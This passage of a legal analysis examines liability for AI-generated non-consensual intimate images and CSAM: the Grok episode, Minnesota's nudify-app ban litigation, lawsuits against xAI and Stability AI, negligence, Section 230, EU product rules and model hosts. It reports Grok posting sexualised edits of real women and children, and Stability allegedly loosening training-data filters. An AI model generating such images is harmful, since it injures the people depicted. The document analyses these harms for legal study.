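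Mike Masnick of Techdirt, who has no sympathy for xAI or nudify apps, concludes that HF 1606 is clearly unconstitutional. That is too confident, because strict scrutiny applies only if a court first rejects the argument about conduct. If one does, the missing exception for consent will be hard to defend. The legislature could have added one without weakening protection for anyone in Helen's position, so it would be difficult to call the law the least restrictive means. Other laws against deepfakes offer limited guidance. Fortune reports that a court blocked California's law on election deepfakes, while Minnesota's had so far survived.

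None of the rulings has decided these questions. Judge Donovan Frank refused a temporary restraining order on 31 July because xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law. On 4 September he refused a preliminary injunction, mainly because of that delay and because xAI had not shown irreparable harm. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reports that xAI had told the court it would suspend features for users in Minnesota rather than risk the fines. The judge called the constitutional issues "complex" and left them for later.

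xAI appealed the same day, and on 2 October the federal appeals court for the region put the law on hold while the case continues, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring ‘nudified’ photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) adds that the order was a single sentence without reasons. The judges may have thought the free-speech claim likely to succeed, or they may simply have disagreed with Judge Frank about the delay.

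### Grok, a deployer that built its own model

The operator of a typical nudify service and the developer of the model it uses can each point to the other's role. xAI could not do this in the Grok episode, because it both built and ran the model. Users asked Grok to undress women or put them in bikinis, and it posted the edited pictures publicly on X, a social network in the same corporate group as xAI.

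xAI first limited the feature to paying customers on X, the step that Steffen Herbold doubted was enough. In mid-January 2026 it announced that Grok on X would no longer edit pictures to put real people in revealing clothing. xAI made these changes quickly, without needing a new scientific method or anyone else's cooperation, and it could have set the same limits before launch. This matters for responsibility because the developer of an open-weight model could not have made the changes at all.

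That does not prove that the limits work. xAI says its image tool now has "rigorous protections", but it has also begun suing users it accuses of evading them. These lawsuits apply the view that users are responsible, with a deployer as the plaintiff. xAI can also be responsible itself, because defeating a good filter is different from typing a plain request into a service without one, and many of the requests in January were plain.

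Minnesota's memorandum quotes a statement to investors by SpaceX, xAI's parent company, that it "may not have insight into, or control over" how third parties use its AI. That sounds odd from a company that receives each request on its own servers, though it would be natural from somebody who publishes weights for download. However, companies write these warnings to cover every product and every possible loss, so the statement is weak evidence of what xAI could see in January. Several victims are suing xAI, and their cases also raise the question of what it owed them as the model's developer.

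JMW's *Non-consensual intimate images*, a law firm's article, reports that Ofcom and the data protection regulator both opened investigations into X, but that Ofcom could not investigate xAI. Ofcom could therefore act against the company that displayed the pictures but not the one that made them. According to Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026), the controversy also prompted ministers to bring into force the English offence of creating such images, which applies to users, months after Parliament had passed it.

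The new laws on tools would not all have covered Grok. The English offence came too late for the January pictures, and a prosecutor would also have to persuade a court that xAI supplied a general assistant for making intimate images. The prosecutor could point to the "Spicy" mode, which SpaceX listed among its risks, and xAI could point to the assistant's many ordinary uses. The EU ban excludes realistic pictures of a partly nude person whose intimate parts are not visible, so it would not cover many of the bikini pictures that made Grok notorious. Minnesota's broader definition, which xAI objects to, probably covers more of them. A definition wide enough to include such images also includes ordinary beach photographs, so a legislature that adopts one needs a consent rule to tell the two apart.

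### Suing operators who are abroad or unnamed

xAI has a known address, lawyers and a great deal of money. The operators of most nudify services are harder to find, and the lawsuits against them have moved slowly as a result.

In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the people behind 16 of the most popular sites, which had drawn over 200 million visits in six months. He relied on California's law against unfair business practices, which lets a city sue on the public's behalf without any victim having to come forward. Some defendants were companies in the United States, Britain and Estonia. His office did not know who the others were, so it sued them under placeholder names, which American courts allow while a plaintiff looks for the real ones. By June 2025 ten of the sites had gone offline or become unavailable in California, and Briver, which the city could collect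 from because it was an American company, had agreed to pay $100,000 and stay out of the business.

The ClothOff case shows how much harder this is for an individual. A teenager in New Jersey sued the app's operator in October 2025, with help from a legal clinic at Yale, after a classmate used the app on a photograph she posted when she was 14. Local authorities had declined to prosecute, citing the difficulty of getting evidence from the suspects' devices. The company she sued is registered in the British Virgin Islands, and her lawyers believe that people in Belarus run it. Months later, her lawyers were still trying to deliver the court papers. A court can eventually rule against a defendant who never appears, but somebody then has to find the defendant's assets in a country whose courts will enforce the ruling.

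Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had less trouble finding a defendant. In June 2025 it sued Joy Timeline HK, the Hong Kong company behind the CrushAI apps, in Hong Kong. Meta accused the company of repeatedly evading its advertising checks to promote the apps on Meta's platforms. Meta had business records about the advertiser and could afford to litigate on another continent. However, it sued over its own advertising rules, so winning would keep the advertisements off its platforms but would not compensate the women in the pictures. Meta's position was also awkward because it had been paid to run thousands of those advertisements.

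The new bans don't remove these obstacles. The English offence applies to British nationals and companies even when they act abroad, and company directors who consented to it can go to prison. But a Belarusian operator with no British connection faces little risk unless he travels. Minnesota's statute gives Minnesota courts jurisdiction whenever the victim lives in the state, but the US Constitution still requires a sufficient link between the defendant and the state. A plaintiff who won would also have to enforce the judgment in the country where the operator keeps his money.

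Defenders of operator liability can reply that it is useful even if it doesn't reach every operator. San Francisco has taken sites offline in California without finding all of their owners, and a ban gives app stores and advertising platforms a clear legal reason to refuse these operators as customers. It may also deter companies that can be located and have a reputation to lose. These effects help future victims more than Helen, who needs an identifiable defendant with the money to pay her.

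## The case for holding the base-model developer responsible

Many operators of nudify services hide, but the company that trained the base model can usually be identified and located, and has some money. It also made choices that nobody further along the chain could make. For example, Stability AI chose Stable Diffusion's training data before any app operator had a copy, and people who want to hold developers responsible think this was the easiest time to prevent abuse. They also argue that a licence forbidding the abuse shows that the developer foresaw it.

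The developer's ability to pay is the weakest part of this argument, because having money does not make a company a wrongdoer. A better version is that a company that expects to pay for the harm will consider it before choosing what to release. But a developer that gives its weights away cannot add the cost of compensation to the price, and not every developer is rich. University researchers in Munich, for example, helped build the first Stable Diffusion.

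### The lawsuits against xAI and Stability AI

In March 2026 three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI in a federal court in California, alleging that a man had used a phone app to turn ordinary photographs of them into CSAM, which he traded online. Lieff Cabraser, a law firm representing them, said at the time that the app used xAI's technology. According to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026), the amended complaint of 14 July adds Stability AI as a defendant and alleges that the app relied on the company's image tools. Victims may need months to find out whose model made a picture.

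Two more plaintiffs joined in July, both because of Grok. One, a woman from Wyoming, alleges that her stepfather used it to make about 7,000 sexual images and videos from a single photograph of her as a child. American companies must report suspected CSAM to NCMEC. The plaintiffs allege that xAI's only report about her contained none of the abusive images and no IP address, and that the company did not answer investigators who asked for the address. These allegations concern how xAI ran a service. The case against Stability depends on what it did before release, because the app did not send it the man's requests and so it had no such records to hand over.

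According to Lieff Cabraser, the plaintiffs allege that Stability trained early versions of Stable Diffusion on a dataset known to contain CSAM. They also allege that Stability knew how to build a safer model because it had already built one. In November 2022 Stability said it had filtered sexual images out of the training data for version 2, and many users objected. CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands* reports the plaintiffs' claim that the company then rolled back its protections to satisfy "disgruntled" users. Stability told reporters that any suggestion that safety is not a top priority is "categorically wrong" and that it has "implemented robust safeguards".

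Independent evidence supports part of the plaintiffs' account. Michigan Public cites a research paper that found version 2 much less popular than the models before and after it, and found that a later model produced a higher proportion of sexual content. But the filter had also removed many ordinary pictures of people, users complained that version 2 drew bodies badly, and Stability loosened the filter within weeks. The evidence therefore doesn't establish whether Stability changed course to win back customers who make pornography or to improve ordinary pictures of people. Internal messages could show which, if the case gets far enough for the plaintiffs to demand them.

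Another class action, filed in January by a South Carolina woman identified as Jane Doe, is against xAI alone. Her *Class Action Complaint* (2026) lists the safeguards that her lawyers consider standard in the industry. The list resembles the one in the EU regulation, but adds paying outside experts to attack the model before release. Only those tests and cleaning the training data help much when a developer publishes its weights, since anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filters.

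That case now has four plaintiffs, including a man and a woman who alleges that her father altered pictures of her as a child, according to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. xAI argued that three of them had accepted terms of service that send lawsuits against X to northern Texas. *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* (Kim, 2026) reported that Judge Casey Pitts had let the plaintiffs remain anonymous. He later refused to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. In New York, by contrast, a judge refused to delay the transfer of another woman's case to Texas, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026). These rulings are procedural, and no judge appears to have decided whether the plaintiffs in either class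 action have a valid claim.

Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, xAI's owner, on 23 November 2026, the first US states to sue over Grok's images. They accuse the company of misleading people about Grok's safety and promoting its "spicy" mode without proper safeguards (Stanciuc, 2026, *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*). Virginia claims that the company saw "a market opportunity for more profits" (Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*). Because the states allege that SpaceX deceived consumers, they may not have to prove that it owed a duty of care to the people in the pictures. A deception claim would work against an open-weight developer only if the developer had misdescribed its model.

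### Negligence and the cost of care

American lawyers often explain reasonable care with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while nobody was aboard. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a defendant is careless for omitting a precaution if

B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of that harm. Juries rarely do the arithmetic, but the formula helps show where people disagree about an open-weight release.

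Suppose an unfiltered model would lead to sexual images of 10,000 people, each of whom would suffer harm valued at $20,000, for a total of $200 million. If filtering the training data costs $2 million, leaving out the filter is careless if it would prevent more than 1% of the harm and reasonable if it would prevent less. But if the filter also makes the model worse at drawing people, at a cost of $18 million to lawful users, the total cost rises to $20 million and the filter has to prevent 10% of the harm to be worthwhile.

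The numbers are invented, but the main dispute about open-weight models is how much of the harm a filter prevents. An abuser can switch to a different model, and a fine-tuner can train the missing ability back in, as a later section discusses. Stability's experience with version 2 shows that the company could build a filtered model, but it also suggests that a filter prevents little while people can keep using the unfiltered version released a few months earlier.

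The burden of preventing these images is also in dispute. The Tennessee teenagers' lawyers claimed in the original *Class Action Complaint* (2026) that xAI could have avoided the injuries "with minimal cost". This is plausible for a company that can check each picture on its own servers, but an open-weight developer has to change the model itself, which affects everyone who uses it. As part of that burden, a court would probably count the losses of illustrators and medical publishers, who have lawful uses for nudity, but not the lost business from people who wanted abusive pictures. A model's popularity does not show how many of its users belong to each group.

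Few people would dispute that L, the harm, is large for each victim, especially a child. NCMEC has entered the Tennessee teenagers' images in a national database, and their lawyers say they will receive a notice each time the images turn up in a criminal case. The probability of abuse also became easier to estimate. In August 2022 a developer had to guess how often people would misuse an open image model, but by 2024 there were years of public evidence. So a later release without a filter is harder to defend than the first one.

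Negligence also requires a duty of care. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), the California Supreme Court held that someone who did not help create a danger has no duty to protect people from a third party, unless a special relationship exists. The plaintiffs can answer that Stability helped create the danger by publishing the model. *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001) is less encouraging for them. In that case, New York's highest court held that gunmakers owed no duty to people shot with illegally obtained handguns, partly because the manufacturers were too remote from the shooters. A developer is at least as remote from the user of a nudify app.

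A developer can also point to the user's intervening crime. But the decorator who left a house unlocked was liable despite the thief's crime, and abuse of real people is one of the main risks that a filter is meant to reduce. A contract with the victim is not always necessary either. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a California radio station ran a contest in which listeners raced to find a disc jockey, and two teenage drivers forced a motorist off the road. The station was liable to his family even though it had no dealings with him. But the drivers were careless rather than malicious, and the station had encouraged the race, so the case is more useful against a company that promotes sexual images than against one that forbids them.

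The developer's best defence on causation may be that the abuser would have made the same picture with another company's model, which is sometimes true. However, if a court accepted this defence whenever a rival model existed, each developer could point to the others and no victim could win against any of them, even if all had been careless. A plaintiff will have a stronger case if she can show that the abuser chose a model because it was less restrictive than others, as the woman from Wyoming alleges of her stepfather.

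### Defective designs and defective components

Product liability depends on whether the product was defective, and California has two tests for a defective design. A design fails the first if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. It fails the second if the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury and the manufacturer cannot prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The second test resembles Hand's formula, but the manufacturer has to prove the balance, so some of the uncertainty about B and L would count against the developer instead of the victim.

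A design claim is harder to make against Stability than against xAI. In their original complaint, the Tennessee plaintiffs alleged that Grok reached its users without substantial change and that the abusers used it as intended. But the operator of a nudify app may have retrained Stable Diffusion before any customer used it, and Stability's terms forbid this kind of use. Both claims are also difficult because American courts have mostly reserved strict product liability for physical injury and property damage, and the plaintiffs' injuries are mainly psychological.

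A base model inside a nudify app is a component of somebody else's product. Under the usual American rule, a component supplier is liable if the component itself was defective, or if the supplier substantially took part in integrating it into the final product and the integration made that product defective. A steelmaker, for example, is not liable for a badly designed oven merely because it sold the steel. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024), a study of copyright, describes a model by itself as "an inert artifact" that only technical experts can use until somebody builds a service around it. This description helps developers, although image models have become much easier to run at home.

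An important American ruling on liability for AI components came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a chatbot. A Florida mother sued Character.AI, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of her claims against all of them proceed, according to the Center for Humane Technology's *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability*. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. She also found that the mother had plausibly alleged that Google, which did not run the app, was liable as a component maker because it had substantially participated in integrating its models into Character.AI's service.

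The case gives limited support for suing Stability. Judge Conway decided only whether the claims could go forward if the mother's allegations were true, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury or appeal court tested the claims. More importantly, the allegations concerned close cooperation between two companies, but an app operator can download Stable Diffusion without telling Stability, so the victims would have to show that the model itself was defective. The ruling is more useful against xAI if, as the teenagers originally alleged, xAI licensed Grok to outside apps and processed their requests on its own servers.

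In *AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025), Beatriz Botero Arcila, a law professor at Sciences Po in Paris, proposes that the companies behind an AI system share responsibility, each being liable if claimants can show it was at fault, with easier rules of proof. She also proposes that courts and regulators use stricter rules, such as product liability, in some cases. Under this approach, a developer that carelessly released its model could not escape responsibility just because it supplied only a component. But a developer that had taken reasonable care would normally not be liable, even if somebody later built a nudify app with the model.

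### Public nuisance and the federal statutes for children

The Tennessee plaintiffs also accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, which their original complaint defines as "an unreasonable interference with a right common to the general public". The classic example is blocking a public road. A private person can usually sue only if she suffered a different kind of harm from the general public, which the people in the pictures can probably show. The claim is attractive because a court can order a defendant to end the nuisance, for example by installing safeguards, as well as to pay.

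American courts disagree about whether selling a lawful product can be a public nuisance. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a judgment against paint companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson because it thought nuisance law should not regulate the sale of lawful products. The California approach suits the claim against xAI, which promoted Grok's "spicy" mode. Plaintiffs using it against Stability would need evidence that the company promoted its model for sexual images of real people, since publishing a model that can make them is not promotion.

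Federal law gives children a stronger claim. Under Masha's Law, a victim of certain federal CSAM offences can recover either her actual losses or a fixed $150,000, plus legal fees, so she does not have to put a dollar figure on her distress. Claims by 1,000 victims would total at least $150 million. The offences include knowingly possessing or distributing CSAM, and knowingly producing it by altering a picture of an identifiable child with intent to distribute the result.

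In the original complaint, these claims depended on what happened on xAI's servers, where Grok allegedly made and stored the pictures before sending them to customers. The plaintiffs would still have to prove that xAI acted knowingly, which is difficult when a machine makes the picture and no employee looks at it. The claims are harder to make against an open-weight developer such as Stability. Stability never had the pictures if the app ran the model on somebody else's computers, and a court would have to accept that a company "produces" whatever other people make with its software.

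The plaintiffs also rely on the Trafficking Victims Protection Act, which lets victims sue anyone who knowingly benefits from taking part in a venture that they knew or should have known engaged in trafficking. To win, the plaintiffs have to persuade a court that making and trading the images amounts to causing a child to take part in a commercial sex act. This stretches the statute a long way, since in several of these cases the abuser needed only an ordinary photograph of the child.

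Neither statute would help Helen, who was an adult when her acquaintance made the picture. She would have to rely on state law, mainly negligence and product liability.

### The general-purpose tool defence

Developers can also invoke *Sony v. Universal* (1984), in which film studios sued Sony because customers used its video recorders to copy television programmes. The US Supreme Court ruled, by five votes to four, that Sony was not liable for selling copying equipment capable of substantial lawful uses. Stable Diffusion has plenty of lawful uses. If this principle applied generally, it would protect the developer of almost any general-purpose model.

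The Supreme Court limited the protection in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), a case about file-sharing software, when it held that a company is liable if it distributes a tool with the object of promoting its use for infringement. Artists suing Stability over its training data relied on a similar theory in *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd*. A California judge let it go forward in 2024 because remarks by Stability's chief executive could plausibly show an intention to induce infringement, according to IPWatchdog's *California Court Issues Mixed Order in Pivotal AI Copyright Case* (2024). A victim of sexual imagery could look for similar remarks, and she would have more evidence of intent against a company that advertises "spicy" pictures than against one that publishes weights with a list of prohibited uses.

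More recent decisions have made it harder to hold a company liable for helping wrongdoers. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in a terrorist attack in Istanbul argued that social media companies had aided the Islamic State group by failing to remove its accounts. The Supreme Court unanimously held that liability required conscious and culpable participation in the attack, and that providing the group with a generally available service did not meet that standard. In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), the Court rejected Mexico's claim that American gunmakers had aided illegal sales by continuing to supply dealers they knew served traffickers. In *Cox v. Sony Music* (2026), it held that an internet provider is liable for its customers' piracy only if it induces the infringement or offers a service tailored to it, and not merely because it knows of the piracy and continues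 to serve them.

The nudify app would fail the *Cox* test because its operator tailored it to abuse, but a base model would normally pass. If the plaintiffs had to show that Stability aided the man in Tennessee, the company's knowledge that some people abuse its models would probably not be enough.

But negligence and product liability don't require plaintiffs to show that. In *Taamneh* and *Cox*, the plaintiffs wanted to hold the companies liable for other people's wrongs, so they had to connect the companies to those wrongs. A negligence plaintiff alleges that the developer itself did wrong by releasing the model without reasonable precautions. *Smith & Wesson* is also a poor guide, because Congress gave gunmakers immunity from most such suits in 2005 and Mexico had to fit its claim into an exception. AI developers have no comparable statute. Section 230, which gives websites immunity,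 may not protect them either. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at Katten, describe a March 2026 ruling that may deny that immunity to platforms whose own AI tools produce advertisements.

Still, these decisions could influence judges in negligence cases. The Supreme Court worried about making every provider of a widely used service responsible for its users' crimes, and a state court deciding whether a developer owes strangers a duty of care will have the same worry. The best answer is a narrow duty to take specific, affordable precautions against a known kind of abuse. A developer that took those precautions would not be liable if someone got around them.

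### Free speech

Publishing a model resembles publishing a book in some ways, and American courts have protected books that readers later used to do harm. A developer could therefore argue that making it pay for publishing weights punishes speech. The protection for books has limits. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let the families of three murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. But the publisher had conceded for the purposes of the case that it intended to help murderers, and no open-weight developer is likely to concede anything similar.

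The defendants in *Garcia* made a different argument, that the chatbot's words were protected speech. Judge Conway was not persuaded at that stage. She wrote that they had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", according to the news site Futurism. That leaves the question open, since she could have reached a different view after hearing more evidence.

Even if a model's pictures are speech, CSAM showing an identifiable real child has no constitutional protection, so the free-speech argument is weakest in the Tennessee case. It is stronger in a case like Helen's, because a filter that removes sexual material also prevents lawful erotic art. A court might therefore be more willing to order compensation for a particular abusive picture than to decide what every future model may be trained on.

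### The EU's new rules on defective products

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which applies to software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, settles several questions still open in the United States. It covers AI systems, whether customers download them or use them online. A victim can sue even if she didn't buy the product, but she has to prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them. The directive's rules on evidence, discussed later, make some of this easier.

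Damage includes "medically recognised damage to psychological health". Helen could therefore claim if the picture caused depression that a doctor diagnosed, but humiliation and anger alone would not be enough. If she proved such an injury, national law would determine how much she could recover for distress.

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use, so a developer cannot rely entirely on a licence that forbids what many users predictably do. EU safety rules also matter, and the new ban on systems without reasonable safeguards against intimate images might help Helen show what safety people are entitled to expect. But the ban covers AI systems, not models on their own, so a developer could dispute its relevance.

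The developer could also rely on *Krone* (2021), in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper containing harmful health advice was not a defective product, because the defect lay in the advice, not the paper. Under the directive, information is still not a product. Helen could answer that her complaint is about the software that generated the picture, not about information in a file that somebody sold. This seems a good answer, but no court has tested it.

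Under the directive, the maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the final product if the component made that product defective. This could apply to a developer whose model an operator builds into an app, even if the two had no contact, so the directive goes further than the reasoning about Google in *Garcia*. The developer has a defence if the defect came from the app's design rather than the model.

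Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially also counts as a manufacturer. An app operator who retrains a model to undress people would therefore be responsible for the result. The original developer can escape liability if the defect probably did not exist when it released the model. This defence favours a developer that filtered its training data, because it can argue that the operator added the dangerous ability. A developer could not argue this if its unmodified model already made realistic nudes of real people.

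The directive also addresses the argument about the intervening crime. A manufacturer's liability is not reduced when someone else's act also contributed to the damage, and the preamble gives the example of a third party exploiting a weakness in a product. Helen would still have to show that the model was defective, but if she did, the developer could not avoid paying by blaming the man from the climbing gym, though it could seek a contribution from him later.

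All of this depends on whether the directive covers a company that gives its weights away. It can, because it applies to products supplied in the course of a commercial activity "whether in return for payment or free of charge". The open-source exemption depends on what counts as open source and what counts as commercial. The preamble describes open-source software as having openly shared source code that people can freely use, change and redistribute. It also treats software as commercial if the supplier receives personal data in exchange, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security or compatibility.

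| Release | Is the developer covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A university group publishes weights under an unrestricted licence | No | Supply is outside commercial activity |
| A company publishes weights free for small users and charges larger businesses | Very probably | Publication is part of its business, and the licence is restricted |
| A company publishes weights under an unrestricted licence to attract customers to its paid service | Probably, but a court could disagree | The directive does not define commercial activity in detail |
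| An app operator builds the university's model into a paid nudify app | The university is not, but the operator is | The operator answers for defects in open-source components |

Stability belongs in the second row because its recent models are free for individuals and small businesses, but companies earning more than $1 million a year need a paid licence. The use restrictions in its licence also make it hard to call the models open source in the directive's sense. The hobbyist who gave away the adapter of Helen's face is probably outside the directive because he did not act commercially. A company could therefore be liable for the base model even though the man who trained the adapter is not.

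For the next few years, timing may matter more than the exemption. Models placed on the market before 9 December stay under the EU's 1985 product liability rules, which did not clearly cover software. These include the 2022 versions of Stable Diffusion, unless a court decides that each new download places a new product on the market. If an app operator builds one of these models into a paid service after that date, the new rules would cover the operator for the whole product, including the model's defects, but might not cover the company that trained the model.

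## The case for holding model hosts and payment companies responsible

People keep using old models for years, whatever the law requires of the companies that trained them. Supporters of holding hosts responsible point out that thousands of people train adapters and many more use them, but most of the public files, both models and adapters, are downloaded from a few websites run by identifiable companies with terms of service. The host in the invented case could delete the adapter of Helen's face and stop further downloads from its site without finding the hobbyist who made it or the man who used it.

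A host also sees more than a developer does, including any complaints about a file. Being well placed to prevent harm does not by itself make a company responsible for it, so supporters add that hosts gained traffic from files their own rules discouraged or prohibited, and sometimes left those files up after complaints.

Card payments depend on even fewer companies than model hosting does. A host or nudify service that charges its customers usually needs to accept cards, so those companies can press it to change.

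### What researchers found on the hosts

The count of 35,000 model variants mentioned earlier comes from *Deepfakes on Demand* by Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), who read the public listings and did not run the models. On Civitai they found 34,439 models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", with 14.9 million downloads since November 2022. Four in five were LoRA adapters. They then sorted 15,349 versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux, another popular model family, by hand and judged that 2,083 were meant to imitate identifiable people. Of those, 96% depicted women. These models made up about 18% of the Civitai sample and 4% of the Hugging Face sample.

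Celebrity adapters are not necessarily sexual. Only 14.5% of the tagged models were also tagged "sexy", and fewer than 1% were tagged "nude" or "nsfw" (not safe for work). But Civitai forbade sexual images of real people on its site, so uploaders had a reason to avoid those words.

Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, analysed 40.6 million images and 231,252 models from Civitai. The site's own data marked 33,804 adapters, about 15% of the total, as imitating real people, and the researchers used the names to identify 16,078 individuals. These are probably mostly the same files as in the earlier count, so the two counts should not be added together. Civitai therefore had a list of these adapters, which matters for its responsibility. The share of images that Civitai did not rate as suitable for everyone rose from 41% to 80% in two years, but that category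 starts at revealing clothing and includes violence, so the rise is weak evidence about abuse.

Civitai also ran a scheme called Bounties, where users offered payment for a model or picture they wanted. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, collected 4,847 requests posted between October 2023 and January 2025. Of these, 323 asked for real people, 289 of them women. Civitai prohibited such requests in August 2024, yet they continued. The site was also supposed to show a notice that only non-sexual images of the person were allowed, but the notice was missing from ten of the 24 explicit requests for real people.

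The widest search, *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026), covered eight hosts and found 23,947 models whose descriptions advertised uses that the hosts' policies prohibit or restrict. Two sites carried 79% of them, but one is an archive that mainly points to files held elsewhere, and the team counted copies separately, so the market is less concentrated than that share suggests. About three-quarters of the models offered sexual content, but the team classified only 935 as imitating real people. The team used a language model to classify the models from their descriptions, and it was right in about 90% of the cases that human experts checked.

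In May 2026, Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for words that people associate with abusive models and found over 29,000 models. This is the largest recent figure but the least informative about abuse, because many of the words are innocent on their own. The results could help a moderator decide where to look first.

These studies support the claim that hosts could remove many of the adapters by acting against a few accounts. One user had uploaded 975 of the celebrity models that Hawkins and colleagues found, while half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one. It is less clear how much this would help Helen. On the 4chan board described earlier, people shared 864 sexual adapters of particular individuals, and *From Celebrities to Anyone* identified 492 different celebrities among the targets. Private individuals more often face tools that need only one photograph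 of them, not an adapter. Hosts carry some of those tools too. Wagner and Cetinic found that one of the 30 most downloaded adapters on Civitai referred to nudifying in its name.

### What Section 230 protects

Section 230's immunity covers only information "provided by another information content provider". If Helen sued an American host for leaving the adapter online, the host would reply that the hobbyist provided it, and would probably win. The immunity applies even if the host knows about the material. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that AOL was immune even though the victim of malicious posts had told the company about them.

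A host can lose the protection if it helps create the material, because the statute treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information as its provider. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court refused immunity to a flat-sharing site for discriminatory questions it required users to answer.

Some model hosts let users train adapters as well as store them. Kamachee and colleagues cite Civitai's figure of 446,000 adapters trained using its site in 2024. If the hobbyist had trained Helen's adapter on the host's computers, the host would find it harder to call the file somebody else's work. However, it could say that it offered the same tool for every face and subject, and American courts have often protected providers of neutral tools.

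A host that also generates pictures on its website is acting as a deployer. The pictures come from the host's own system, so they are a poor fit for Section 230, which covers information provided by others. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have said it does not cover generative AI, and Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023. A host could still argue that the user's request supplied the harmful part. The March 2026 ruling on AI-made advertisements goes against that argument, but no appeals court appears to have settled the question for pictures.

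Section 230 also has an exception for intellectual property. Many states let people sue over commercial use of their name or face, and federal appeals courts disagree about whether such a claim falls within the exception. The court covering Pennsylvania held in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021) that it does, while the court covering California held in 2007 that only federal intellectual property law counts. This disagreement matters more to actors than to Helen, because her face has little commercial value.

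### Duties to remove and to stop helping

Since 19 May 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act has required platforms that mainly carry users' content to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty, and Helen cannot sue under it. Ding and colleagues point out that the duty applies only to the channels through which people distribute images. They reviewed 63 state laws on intimate deepfakes and found only five explicitly directed at technology companies.

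If a complaint would show a careful host, without a detailed legal examination, that material is illegal, the EU's Digital Services Act requires the host to act quickly to keep its protection from liability. The Act forbids governments from requiring hosts to monitor everything users upload. Its definition of illegal content covers information that breaks the law "in itself or in relation to an activity", which is broad enough to include a model file.

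EU data protection law may require more. In *Russmedia* (December 2025), an anonymous user had posted an advertisement on a Romanian website falsely offering sexual services from a woman, with her photographs and telephone number. The Court of Justice held that the site should have checked before publication whether the advertisement contained sensitive data and whether the woman had agreed, and that it could not use the hosting protection to avoid these duties. A listing for a sexual model of a named woman looks similar. The hobbyist's listing is a harder case because it describes a portrait tool, and a name and an ordinary photograph are not sensitive data in the legal sense.

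California's AB 621, in force since January 2026, targets companies that support nudify services. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly helps to make or share sexual deepfakes can be liable to the person shown. A company that supplies an essential service to a nudify site is presumed to be breaking the law if it does not stop within 30 days of receiving evidence. This could cover cloud and payment companies. A general model host might also be supplying a nudify service, though it is not one itself. Defendants will probably argue that Section 230 overrides the state law.

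An Australian industry standard in force since December 2024 covers model hosts, which it calls "model distribution platforms", with penalties of up to A$49.5 million. In November 2025 the regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, announced that Hugging Face had changed its terms to require users to reduce the risk of their models producing child abuse or pro-terror material. The standard does not cover sexual images of adults, but the Commissioner can order a service to remove the images themselves within 24 hours.

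The table applies these rules to Helen, assuming in each row that she is in the place concerned.

| Rule | The sexual picture, if someone posts it on a public site | The adapter on the model host |
|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Site must remove it within 48 hours of her request | No duty, unless the file itself counts as an image |
| Digital Services Act | Site must act quickly or lose its protection | Same, if the adapter is illegal under EU or national law |
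| AB 621 | Liability for knowingly or recklessly helping | Liability only if the host helps in the same way |
| Australian rules | Site must remove it within 24 hours of an order | Standard does not cover adults |

California will also bar hosts from knowingly offering generators that do not mark their output, from January 2027.

### Is a model file an image?

The TAKE IT DOWN Act would cover adapters if the law treated the numbers in a model as a picture in another form. This reading has some basis, because American federal law defines a visual depiction to include stored data "capable of conversion into a visual image", and the Act borrows that definition. Mai and colleagues note that Ofcom's guidance in Britain contains a similar rule. These rules stop offenders from escaping the law by keeping pictures in compressed files.

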